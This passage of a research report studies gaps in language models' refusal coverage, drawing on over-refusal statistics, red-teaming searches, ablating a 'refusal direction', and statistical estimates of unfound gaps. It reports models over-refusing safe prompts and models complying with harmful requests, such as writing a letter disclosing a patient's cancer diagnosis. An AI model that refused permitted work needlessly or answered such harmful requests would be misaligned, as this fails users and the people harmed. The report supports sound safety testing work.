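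To test directly whether wording triggers refusals, testers could rewrite routine biology tasks without the alarming terms, keep the biology the same, and see whether refusals fall. For a topic where the model fails to refuse dangerous requests, they could add a sentence to each prompt that states the danger openly. If the model then refuses, it has some rule against the subject but needs a cue to apply it. If it still answers, the wording is probably not the problem.

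### What narrow refusal training teaches

Developers can't write training examples for every dangerous request, so they depend on refusals carrying over from the subjects in the training data to other subjects. A topic gap could be a subject they didn't carry over to. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) measured how far refusals spread from a single subject. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests about political persuasion, such as writing propaganda. They tested it on three general sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous.

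| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful political requests | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers on three general benchmarks (average) | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusal of safe prompts in XSTest | 2% | 74% |

After training on forty thousand political prompts, the model also gave fewer unsafe answers about weapons and crime. This could be transfer, but the model may instead have learned to refuse anything suspicious, which would explain both the fall in unsafe answers and its refusal of most of XSTest.

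If we count every safe answer on the general benchmarks as a refusal, Youden's J falls from 0.74 − 0.02 = 0.72 before training to 0.999 − 0.74 = 0.26 after it. By this rough measure, the model became much worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones that resemble them. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the model would presumably refuse far fewer than 74% of everyday questions.

But if the model had refused 74% of all requests at random, unsafe answers would have fallen to about 7%, not 0.14%. It must have been reacting to something that harmful requests have in common, which may be only that they look alarming, as XSTest's safe prompts also do.

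López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the safety gain from the rise in false refusals. Some of their other runs, which added harmless questions with answers to the training data, suggest that part of the gain is real. When they replaced answers taken from another dataset with the model's own checked answers, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers on the general benchmarks rose only modestly. If all the safety had come from blanket refusal, it should have disappeared along with the false refusals.

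Broader training still seems the better way to get broad coverage. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with ThinkSafe, a similar earlier method that takes harmful prompts from many subjects. ThinkSafe's published results average 5.6% unsafe answers on the same three benchmarks, with a false refusal rate of only 1.2%. The test conditions may differ slightly.

The experiment also suggests one way training could create a gap. To produce training examples, the researchers instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and kept the refusals that passed an automated check. On the first attempt, 8,009 prompts, or about 20%, yielded no usable refusal. The usual procedure drops such prompts, though they may be the ones the model most needs to learn to refuse. If many of them belong to one subtopic, the finished model will have seen few examples from it. Retrying with stronger instructions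 reduced the failures to 79, but López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that recovering these examples made the final model better than the alternatives did.

Correcting over-refusal can also weaken refusals of harmful requests on the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political prompts, one harmful and one harmless, with both prompts in a pair on the same subject, and added harmless prompts of this kind to the training data. Wrongful refusals of new harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The benefit outweighs the loss in most deployments, but a developer who makes many such corrections on one subject should retest harmful requests on it.

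All of this evidence concerns one subject and mostly one small model. A leading model has already been trained to refuse on many subjects, so refusals trained on one more may spread less, or differently.

### A shared refusal direction

Research on the inside of models may explain why the effects of narrow training spread so far. A model represents a request internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers average these numbers over requests the model refuses and over requests it answers, and call the difference between the two averages a refusal direction. Removing this direction makes the model refuse less. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that doing so cut one model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, and that the directions for different kinds of task were very similar.

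If a model uses the same refusal direction for many subjects, training it on political requests could make it more likely to refuse requests about all of them. That would fit both the fall in unsafe answers and the rise in false refusals in López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, though they didn't look inside the model to check.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that the directions differ between them. The categories don't correspond to subjects, and prompts about politics and law appear in all 11, so subject alone can't explain the differences.

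*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares safety refusals with knowledge refusals, where the model declines because it doesn't know the answer. In six small models, the internal directions for the two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's internal state also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Transfer between two similar kinds of refusal can therefore be much stronger one way than the other. It is unknown whether the same is true between two dangerous subjects.

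A shared refusal direction can't explain a topic gap by itself, because it concerns how the model refuses, and in a gap the model may never identify the request as one to refuse. Researchers with access to the model's weights could test this by measuring how far prompts from the gap move the internal state along that direction, compared with refused prompts from neighbouring subtopics. If the gap's prompts hardly move it, the model isn't treating them as dangerous. The measurement wouldn't explain a gap in what outside filters block, because those filters are separate programs.

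### Missing knowledge

Gaps in a model's knowledge can make its refusal coverage look better than it is. A model that has not learned how to do something dangerous may give an empty or evasive answer, and testers may count this as a refusal. The model's successor might have learned how and give the answer.

Jiang and colleagues tried to find out how often models give safe answers out of ignorance. They took harmful requests that five models had handled safely and asked each model whether it knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. In most cases the model said yes, so most of the safe answers were probably real refusals. A model's assessment of its own knowledge isn't very reliable, but the result gives no sign that ignorance was the main reason.

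Gaps could also occur because a model doesn't recognise that a substance or method is dangerous. GPT-4.1 classified 72% of SOSBench prompts as referring to a hazard by a technical term, formula or code, or as requiring professional knowledge to understand. Testers could present the same request with the hazard's everyday name and with its technical name. If the model refuses the everyday version but refuses the technical version much less often, that would suggest it doesn't recognise that both names refer to the same hazard.

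Knowing more about a subject doesn't seem to be enough to make a model refuse. BioMistral, a small model specialised in biology, gave violating answers to 90% of SOSBench's biology prompts. Specialised training can damage earlier safety training, so this result may not show the effect of knowledge alone. The Beam report has stronger evidence. All 13 of its models scored at least 48% on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where 31% is better than the median expert. Ten of them still refused less than 36% of BioTIER's harmful prompts.

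Removing knowledge from a model has had a narrow effect. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of the open model Mixtral from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Violations fell from 79% to 57% in biology but by only about one percentage point in chemistry, and they changed by no more than about three points in the other four sciences. A developer can't count on this method to close gaps in neighbouring subjects.

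Models may have the knowledge but not use it to judge the request. Wintermute and colleagues tested this by asking agents to decide whether to accept each task, without carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the tasks with hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they were just given the task. But GPT-5.5 also refused about 20% of routine tasks when asked to judge them, compared with 4% when it wasn't, not counting filter blocks. Being asked to judge tasks seems to have made it more likely to refuse in general. Wintermute and colleagues call the improvement preliminary because filters blocked so many tasks that few reached the agents.

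Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for a gap like CA-1, which includes some of the most capable models available at the time. It better explains differences between small models, or failures on obscure technical names.

### When a gap is a disagreement

Every topic gap depends on a judgment about what the model *should* refuse. SecureBio and its partners made that judgment for BioTIER. A developer may have considered the same subject and chosen to allow it, in which case the model is working as intended and the disagreement is about policy.

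Weidener and colleagues found a wide range of refusal rates on identical prompts, which suggests that companies make different choices. In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues looked for patterns in which prompts each model refused. The main pattern, accounting for 61% of the variation, was how often a model refused. A smaller one, accounting for 10%, separated Anthropic's models from recent models by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A tester who writes mostly conceptual prompts could therefore report GPT-5.5's answers as a gap when OpenAI considers them legitimate science teaching.

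Developers also protect some of their own models more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of BioTIER's harmful prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, while most of Anthropic's larger models refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's decision to apply its strictest protections to its most capable models. That decision explains the low rates without a flaw in the training.

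Specialised advice is probably another case of this. Bad medical or legal advice can harm a person who relies on it, but useful advice may help them a great deal. The 47% that Li and colleagues measured may be due more to disagreement over when such advice is acceptable than to an inability to recognise it.

Sometimes a policy omits a subject that nobody decided to permit. López-Ávila and colleagues cite LlamaGuard-3, a widely used filter whose elections category covers false information about voting but not political manipulation. A public service using this filter might reasonably consider the omission of manipulation a gap, but some of the same requests would be ordinary business for a company that sells campaign software. Wintermute and colleagues likewise argue that no single pattern of refusals is right for every product, since a public assistant and a service for verified scientists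 have different users.

Before calling a low refusal rate a gap, testers should check the developer's policy on the subject and ask the developer if it's unclear. If the policy forbids the requests, the model is failing by the developer's own standard. If the policy expressly permits them, testers who object have to argue that the policy is wrong, because more refusal training won't resolve that disagreement. If the policy doesn't mention them, the developer has to decide whether to allow them before anyone can say whether the model needs fixing.

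The public evidence suggests that the gap in CA-1 is an oversight rather than a deliberate choice. The experts put CA-1 among the subjects that a model should refuse for everyone, and the four Claude models that answered half or more of its prompts refuse almost everything else in that group. They also refused some CA-1 prompts, so Anthropic probably didn't decide to allow the whole theme. It may still have chosen to allow part of the theme that the experts would refuse. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know the subject, but SecureBio says its detailed taxonomy can help developers repair such gaps. If a developer that knows the subject later raises its model's refusal rate in CA-1 while its rates in other themes stay the same, it probably agreed that the model should have refused.

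## Estimating how many gaps remain unfound

BioTIER revealed the CA-1 gap because its experts had listed that theme. Finding gaps that nobody listed requires an open search, which will nearly always miss some. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) states that its evaluators are "very unlikely to have discovered all forms of relevant undesirable behaviour". They are still working on ways to tell what share of possible scenarios their tests have covered.

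In the invented fraud example, the fraud investigators and a generalist red team both carry out an open search. Together they file 60 reports, each describing a harmful request that the model answered. After sorting the reports, the team counts 18 distinct gaps, most of them narrower than the 40 types of request on its list. Seven gaps have only one report each, and the most obvious gap has 14:

| Reports per gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
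|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gaps | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Measuring how widely a search has ranged

The simplest measure of breadth is the share of taxonomy cells that the search has reached. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) divides attacks on language models into 24 cells and finds that three public benchmarks together reach six of them, or four if partly covered cells don't count. The measure counts a cell with one finding the same as a cell with a hundred, and it excludes anything outside the taxonomy.

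Entropy measures how evenly the findings are spread. If pᵢ is the share of reports in category i, and S is the number of categories, then

entropy H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and evenness = H ÷ ln S.

Evenness is 1 when every category has the same number of reports. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies ecologists' methods to software testing, gives an example with two categories, where a 50–50 split has an evenness of 1 and a 90–10 split has 0.47.

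The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two reports picked at random belong to different categories:

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used versions of both measures to compare runs of an automated red-teaming tool. When Gemini 3.7 Flash directed the search, the evenness across the kinds of harm achieved was 0.90. With the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it was 0.59, because that model's successes were concentrated on fewer kinds of harm.

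If each gap is treated as a category, the fraud search has an evenness of 0.86 and a Gini–Simpson index of 0.89. Neither measure helps much in judging whether the search found the rare gaps. If the teams had missed all seven gaps that were reported only once, the Gini–Simpson index would have fallen only to 0.86, and evenness would have risen to 0.90. A search that found only two gaps, each the same number of times, would have perfect evenness.

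Text embeddings can measure variety without categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a text, and texts with similar meanings should have similar lists. The usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. The average distance between prompts shows how varied they are, but the embedding model determines which kinds of variety it reflects.

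In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of diversity that depends on the topics of prompts rather than their wording. They compared embeddings from safety filters, which have to recognise harmful subjects, with a word-level measure and ordinary sentence embeddings. Each row of the table gives the range of scores over three sets of prompts, multiplied by 100. A good measure should score the first row higher than the second.

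| Prompts | Words | Sentence embeddings | LLaMA-Guard | DuoGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 1.1–3.7 | 20.9–27.2 | 10.9–15.2 | 11.2–14.7 | 12.5–26.3 |
| Many templates, one topic | 2.7–8.6 | 25.7–49.7 | 2.6–5.3 | 9.9–16.6 | 13.7–19.3 |

The word-level and sentence measures mostly rank the prompts backwards, giving higher scores to those that keep asking about one subject in different ways. LLaMA-Guard's embeddings separate the two rows cleanly, but those of the other two filters don't, so Ding and colleagues chose LLaMA-Guard. The choice is sensible, but a filter trained on a fixed set of harms may not distinguish subjects that its developers never considered, and those subjects are the most likely to contain a gap.

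### Success rate and topic diversity

Most red-teaming studies measure how often attacks succeed, but few measure how varied the attacks are. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported a success rate. Eight reported a word-level measure of diversity, three reported a similarity measure, and one reported a measure of diversity along several dimensions.

A search optimized only for success tends to repeat itself. Ding and colleagues found that among existing automated methods, those with higher success rates had lower topic diversity. One method produced text mostly about hackers, and another mostly about assassins. The second scored 20.9 for variety of wording, almost the same as RedTopic's 21.9, but 1.1 for variety of topic, compared with RedTopic's 13.9. Measuring only variety of wording would have made its search look broad.

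He et al. found the same trade-off when they counted distinct vulnerabilities. A version of their tool that only followed up promising leads succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 vulnerabilities. A version that only looked for new ones succeeded in 40% and found 81. The second version is clearly better for finding gaps, despite its lower success rate.

The trade-off can be avoided. RedTopic, which rewards both success and topic variety, balanced the two better than earlier methods did. Combining the two versions of ASPIRE raised the success rate to 52.4% and the number of vulnerabilities to 96. But a team that pays its testers for each harmful answer, whether or not it is a new kind, will probably get many reports about the same few gaps.

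### Comparing one search with another

A team that files more reports will find more distinct gaps even if it is no better at looking for them. A random 30 of the fraud team's 60 reports would cover about 13 of the 18 gaps on average. A rival team that found 13 gaps in 30 reports therefore searched just as broadly, even though its total is lower.

Ecologists correct for this by rarefaction, calculating how many species the larger sample would have contained at the smaller sample's size. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) includes a comparison at equal sample size for the same reason, since its measure of coverage grows with the number of successful attacks. A comparison at equal cost instead shows which search finds more for the money, and a team that files twice as many reports in the same time deserves credit for them.

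Scoring a search against the taxonomy that generated its prompts is circular. AUTOPI writes prompts for each entry in a published taxonomy of attack techniques, and against one model it succeeded with more than 90% of those techniques. No rival method exceeded 65%. Some of this lead could come from the scoring, because only AUTOPI was working through the list. Anything a rival found outside the list would not count toward its score.

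Damianakis and Psounis try to limit the problem by labelling every successful attack from its text alone, ignoring what the tool was meant to write. They also measure embedding distances, which don't depend on the taxonomy. A fraud team could instead ask people who haven't seen its list of subtopics to group the reports themselves.

### The chance that the next report is new

All these measures describe what a search found. Ecologists and software testers estimate what a search missed by looking at its rarest findings. If almost every gap has several reports, the search has probably found most of what it can find. If many gaps have only one report, there are probably others that the testers missed by chance.

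The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma codes, turns this into a probability. If f₁ is the number of gaps with exactly one report and n is the number of reports, the chance that the next report describes a new gap is about

f₁ ÷ n = 7 ÷ 60, or 12%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 60 reports at random. The chance that none of the other 59 includes its gap is 7/60, because seven of the reports describe a gap that no other report does. At this rate, the teams can expect a new gap about once every nine reports.

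This figure is rough. Under a general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an estimate from 60 reports will be within 67 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, a range too wide to be useful. That guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, which for 60 reports implies a typical error of less than 13 points, still as large as the estimate itself. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) use an automated search to find better formulas for each sample, with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. This would reduce the typical error by only about a tenth, so the fraud team would gain more from collecting more reports.

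Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the same fraction to decide whether software is ready for release. They show that on average it overestimates the chance of meeting an undiscovered defect, so they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at or above the true chance in only 53% of runs. A team that needs an upper limit it can rely on from a single small sample should therefore add a margin for error.

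The meaning of the 12% also depends on who is searching. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that if the reports come from ordinary users, the fraction estimates how many users will meet an undiscovered defect. Böhme's reports come from a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many generated inputs, so his estimates apply only to what that fuzzer can reach. The fraud team's 12% applies to the next report from the same two groups, working in the same way and in the same proportions. It doesn't give the chance that a criminal will find a new gap, or that the next prompt will reveal one. If the 60 failures came from 1,500 prompts, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new gap would be about 7 ÷ 1,500, or 0.5%.

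This works only if the team keeps duplicate reports. Many bug trackers keep one entry per bug, which would leave every gap with exactly one report. The formula would then give 18 ÷ 18, or a 100% chance that the next report describes a new gap.

### The number of gaps still to find

Chao's estimator uses the gaps with two reports as well as those with one. If S is now the number of gaps found and f₂ is the number with exactly two reports, the estimated total is

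S + f₁² ÷ (2f₂) = 18 + 7² ÷ (2 × 4) = 24.1.

On this estimate, about six gaps remain unfound. The formula would be right on average if the unfound gaps were as easy to find as those with one or two reports. Among equally easy gaps, the numbers with zero, one and two reports follow a fixed pattern, so the number with none can be calculated from the other two. Seven gaps with one report and four with two fit an average of 2 × 4 ÷ 7 = 1.14 reports per gap. At that rate, 7 ÷ 1.14, or about six, gaps should have no reports.

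If some gaps are harder to find than others, more than six will be missing. Chao's estimate is therefore a minimum, apart from sampling error, however the gaps vary in difficulty. For this reason, *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, treats the estimated share found as a maximum. The fraud team has probably found at most about three quarters of the gaps.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer had found 4,944 distinct paths through an image-processing program after 12 hours, and Chao's formula put the total at about 6,370. After 24 hours, the estimate had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the formula gave a total of 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore nearly a fifth too high and the 24-hour one slightly too low, which is good for a method that uses so little information. However, the fraud team has only 60 reports,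 while the fuzzer had run more than 60 million inputs by the first estimate.

With so few reports, a single one can change the estimate a lot. If one of the four gaps reported twice had been reported only once, the estimate would be 29 gaps. If one of the gaps reported once had been reported a second time, it would be 22.

The team can test the estimate by using it to make a prediction. A formula that Böhme takes from ecology gives the number of new gaps to expect from m further reports, where f₀ is the estimated number unfound:

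new gaps = f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ ÷ (n × f₀ + f₁))ᵐ].

With f₀ = 6.1 and m = 60, the expected number of new gaps is about four. If the next 60 reports reveal ten, the first estimate was probably far too low. Ecologists usually avoid predicting beyond twice the original sample size, so 60 more reports is about the limit here.

These predictions assume that the chance of finding each gap stays the same throughout the search. But human testers who find a gap usually look for others close to it, and some fuzzers do something similar. In Böhme's example, ten minutes into the run, the method predicted that the fuzzer would have tested 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program. A fraud investigator could cause the same kind of jump by noticing that the model will help with anything involving, say, invoices.

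### Capture–recapture with two teams

Another way to estimate the total number of gaps is to compare what two teams found. To estimate a fish population, ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the population caught the first time. Software engineers have used the method since the early 1990s, treating the defects each inspector finds as a catch.

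In the fraud example, the experts found 13 gaps, the generalists found nine, and four appear in both sets. The experts therefore found four of the generalists' nine, or 44%. If they found 44% of all gaps, their 13 imply a total of

13 × 9 ÷ 4 = 29.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

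(13 + 1) × (9 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 27.

Together the teams found 18 gaps, so about nine remain. The usual 95% interval for Chapman's estimate runs from 14 to 40. Since the teams have already found 18, the data are compatible with anything from no gaps remaining to about 22. Cook, in a blog post on the method, argues that even a poor estimate is useful as a warning. If one tester finds 15 bugs and another finds 20, but only three are the same, they can't assume that the 32 they found are nearly all there are.

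### When the assumptions fail

The two-team estimate assumes that each team is as likely to find a gap the other team found as one the other team missed. This is rarely true, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

The estimate will be too low if some gaps are hard for every team to find. Suppose there are 40 gaps, 10 easy and 30 hard, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Two teams will find about nine gaps each and share about four, nearly all of them easy. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate will then be about 21, roughly half the true number. The overlap makes the search look more complete than it is because both teams tend to find the same easy gaps.

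The estimate is too high when the teams search in different places. Suppose there are 24 gaps, half technical and half everyday. The experts find three quarters of the technical gaps and a quarter of the everyday ones, and the generalists do the reverse. Each team finds 12, they share between four and five, and the estimate is 32. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an example with two methods of counting citations, one by label and the other by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. Writers can cite by label or name and don't need to do both, so the small overlap was weak evidence of how many citations both methods had missed.

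The fraud team probably has both problems and can't tell from the data which is larger. It chose experts and generalists because they would look in different places, which inflates the estimate of 27. But if neither group would think of some kinds of fraud, 27 could still be too low. The agreement between Chao's estimate and Chapman's doesn't help much, since both are based on the same 18 gaps and neither includes gaps that both groups are unable to find.

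Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture–recapture could estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, including any missing from every log, in runs where the true number was known. With two logs that lost records during the same breakdowns, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. A similar method that also used a record of the system's final state succeeded in 269 of the same runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

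Theodoro's results suggest that a second team is most useful when its blind spots are unrelated to the first team's. They also show that a team can't tell from the estimate itself when it is wrong. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, yet it was hardly any wider than before. The team therefore has to judge whether the estimate is believable from how it set up the search. With a third team, the calculation could allow for links between pairs of teams, but it would still depend on an assumption about all three that the data can't test.

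Deciding which reports describe the same gap is probably the biggest difficulty with refusals. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the interval contained the true count about 95% of the time when records had exact identification numbers, but 40% when the method matched records by what the action did. Fraud gaps have no such numbers, and one person may count a fake flood appeal and a fake earthquake appeal as one gap while another counts two.

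| What the team decides | Distinct gaps | Chance that the next report is new | Chao's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original sorting | 18 | 12% | 24.1 |
| Merge two single-report gaps into one | 17 | 8% | 19.5 |
| Split a two-report gap into two | 19 | 15% | 32.5 |
| Drop three single-report gaps as chance failures | 15 | 7% | 17.0 |

The two-team estimate is just as sensitive. If the team decides that one of the four shared gaps is really two gaps, Chapman's estimate rises from 27 to 34. If it decides that another gap found by the experts matches one found by the generalists, the estimate falls to 22.

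The last row of the table matters because a model that refuses 99% of requests in a subtopic will still answer one occasionally, and a tester may report that answer as a gap. These chance failures usually have only one report each, so they inflate both estimates. Before calculating anything, the team should test each single-report gap with several new prompts to confirm that it is real, and leave those checks out of the 60. It should also write down in advance when two reports count as the same gap, have two people sort the reports separately, and publish the estimates from both sortings.

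### Uses with language models

No published study appears to have used these estimators on gaps in a model's refusals or on red-team findings. The closest work uses them to study other model behavior. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could produce but hasn't yet, by repeatedly prompting it for examples and counting how often each appears. Including the unseen theorems changed the ranking of the models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses Good–Turing in its theory of why models generate false statements.

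Theodoro mentions two uses of capture–recapture that are closer to testing. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is, treating each of several kinds of audit as a catch. The other estimates the number of labelling errors in a dataset, using several language models as judges. The second use produced valid intervals, but they were too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found. The same could easily happen with 18 fraud gaps.

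Nobody seems to have measured how quickly new kinds of failure turn up as testing continues, either. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of distinct failure types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, so each doubling of the failures would add about the same number of new types. It acknowledges that this still needs to be tested by taking samples of different sizes from one setting and counting the failure types in each. A red team that keeps its duplicate reports could do this with almost no extra work.

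Testing the estimators directly would require a model whose gaps are already known. Researchers could train a small open model to refuse requests across a domain except for a secret list of subtopics, and check which of those it answers. They could then ask several teams to search for the gaps and compare each estimate with the true number. The planted gaps would need to be about as hard to find as natural ones, which is difficult to arrange, but the test would at least show whether 60 reports are enough to make these methods worth using.

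## Choosing testers: the evidence on experts and generalists

No published study appears to have given an expert panel and a generalist red team the same model, instructions and time, and counted the gaps in refusals that each group found. The evidence on which group to choose is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from tests of medical advice and social bias, where testers look for wrong or offensive answers, not missing refusals. These tests are still useful because finding a gap takes several abilities, and expertise may help with some more than others. A tester has to think of the request, get the model to answer it, and recognise that the answer is harmful.

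### The case for experts

Experts know about subtopics that other people would leave out of a test. In 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge on cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), it first asked specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, which biases mattered most in their countries. It offered them nine broad categories, including gender and religion, but the Indian participants added caste and ranked it first. The Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country tends to work against the young.

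Most adults in India could have suggested caste, so this example supports asking people who know the setting, even those without professional qualifications. Other failures take professional training to notice. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a 79-year-old woman with severe knee pain that told the model to answer as a joint-replacement surgeon. GPT-4o suggested replacing the knee. The testers thought she probably had sciatica, another nerve problem or an inflamed bursa, none of which justifies that operation. The answer would have looked careful and well organised to a reader without medical training.

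Experts may also think of harmful requests that come up in ordinary professional work. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), a tester writing as a doctor asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, which the doctor planned to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace. The model wrote the letter, and it also answered inappropriately when the tester proposed leaving a voice message for the receptionist or telling the patient's best friend instead. A tester who thinks of privacy violations as stolen databases might not have tried these requests. The failure is close to a topic gap, because the tester made the request in plain words and the model should have declined to disclose the diagnosis that way.

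The main weakness of experts is that each knows only a small area. Balazadeh and colleagues had specialists in cancer, liver disease, emergency medicine and paediatrics, among others, but acknowledge that many clinical specialties were missing. A panel of ten doctors may test their own specialties well but test little of the rest of medicine.

### The case for generalists

Generalists can send far more prompts than specialists. BioTIER's 15 specialists wrote 542. Participants in a month-long public competition in 2025, run with the UK's AI Security Institute, made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, according to the organiser, Gray Swan (2025). About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800, or less than ten cents per attempt and about $2.77 per success, not counting the cost of running the competition.

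Generalists may also use words that experts wouldn't. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, contrast medical exam questions with those patients ask. The exam questions are long and technical, and contain everything needed to find the one right answer. Patients ask things like "How do you fix numbness?" and leave out facts that a doctor would need. This variety is valuable for testing refusals too, because Zhou and colleagues found that rewording can turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

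In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that the public can also improve coverage by bringing its own ideas of harm. They cite the criticism that a developer's red team tends to use the developer's categories and may not be diverse enough. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders, but it applies to outside experts as well as the general public.

Skill at attacking models is the generalists' other advantage, but it matters less for topic gaps, where there is no refusal to get past.

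### What clinicians found

Balazadeh and colleagues held their workshop in August 2024, before a conference on machine learning in healthcare. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert. They had about two hours to think of realistic uses for a model in clinical work and report answers that could cause harm. They reported 32 prompts.

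Two to four months later, the organisers ran the prompts again on several models. In 37 cases they could repeat a prompt on the same model where a group had reported a problem, and the problem recurred in 27 of them (73%). The rate ranged from three out of six for Mistral 7B to eight out of nine for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The problems also appeared in 62 of 103 tests on models where nobody had reported them, though GPT-4o had only four of the 14 problems first found on other models.

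Most of the findings were therefore not flukes. Ten did not reappear, which may have been because the model had been updated or because its answers vary by chance, and a single rerun isn't enough to tell which. The results also don't show that clinicians' findings last longer than other people's, because every group included a clinician and nobody repeated a similar exercise without clinicians.

A non-clinician could have spotted some of the problems. One group uploaded the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelling one copy "before" the operation and the other "after". GPT-4o described a significant improvement. Anyone could have seen that the pictures were identical, though it may have taken someone who works with X-rays to think of the test.

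Chang and colleagues' event was larger, with 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. Their 376 prompts went to four versions of ChatGPT. Six medically trained reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate. About half of those contained factual errors, a third showed bias and a tenth violated privacy.

All four versions answered 198 of the prompts appropriately and 12 inappropriately. For the other 166 prompts, or 44%, the result depended on the version. The older GPT-3.5 answered 81 prompts appropriately that at least one newer version did not. Expert findings therefore need retesting after an update, even if the new model is better on average, as these newer versions were.

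Draelos and colleagues used physicians only as judges. They took 222 questions about common health problems from search-engine data, put them to four chatbots, and had 15 physicians rate the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's. They considered 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% of those from Llama and GPT-4o. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, so the study can't show how often a second physician would have agreed.

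Ordinary questions can expose dangerous answers if someone qualified reads the answers. A non-specialist could think to ask how to treat a baby's high fever. But many readers would not notice if the answer failed to say that a fever above 38°C in a baby under three months old needs emergency care, an omission used as an example in the rating instructions.

They may even do so more often than questions written by experts. Both studies tested GPT-4o and defined an unsafe answer similarly, as one that could harm a patient if followed. Chang and colleagues' reviewers found a safety problem in 14 of GPT-4o's 376 answers, or 3.7%, about a quarter of the rate in Draelos and colleagues' study. However, Draelos and colleagues chose questions seeking advice because those were the most likely to lead to harm, while Chang and colleagues included tasks such as summarising text. The two studies also used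 different reviewers. Still, the comparison suggests that a team shouldn't assume experts' questions are the harder test.

All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. The studies also mostly measured bad medical advice, which a developer would usually correct by improving the answer, not by making the model refuse.

### Crowdworkers and public competitions

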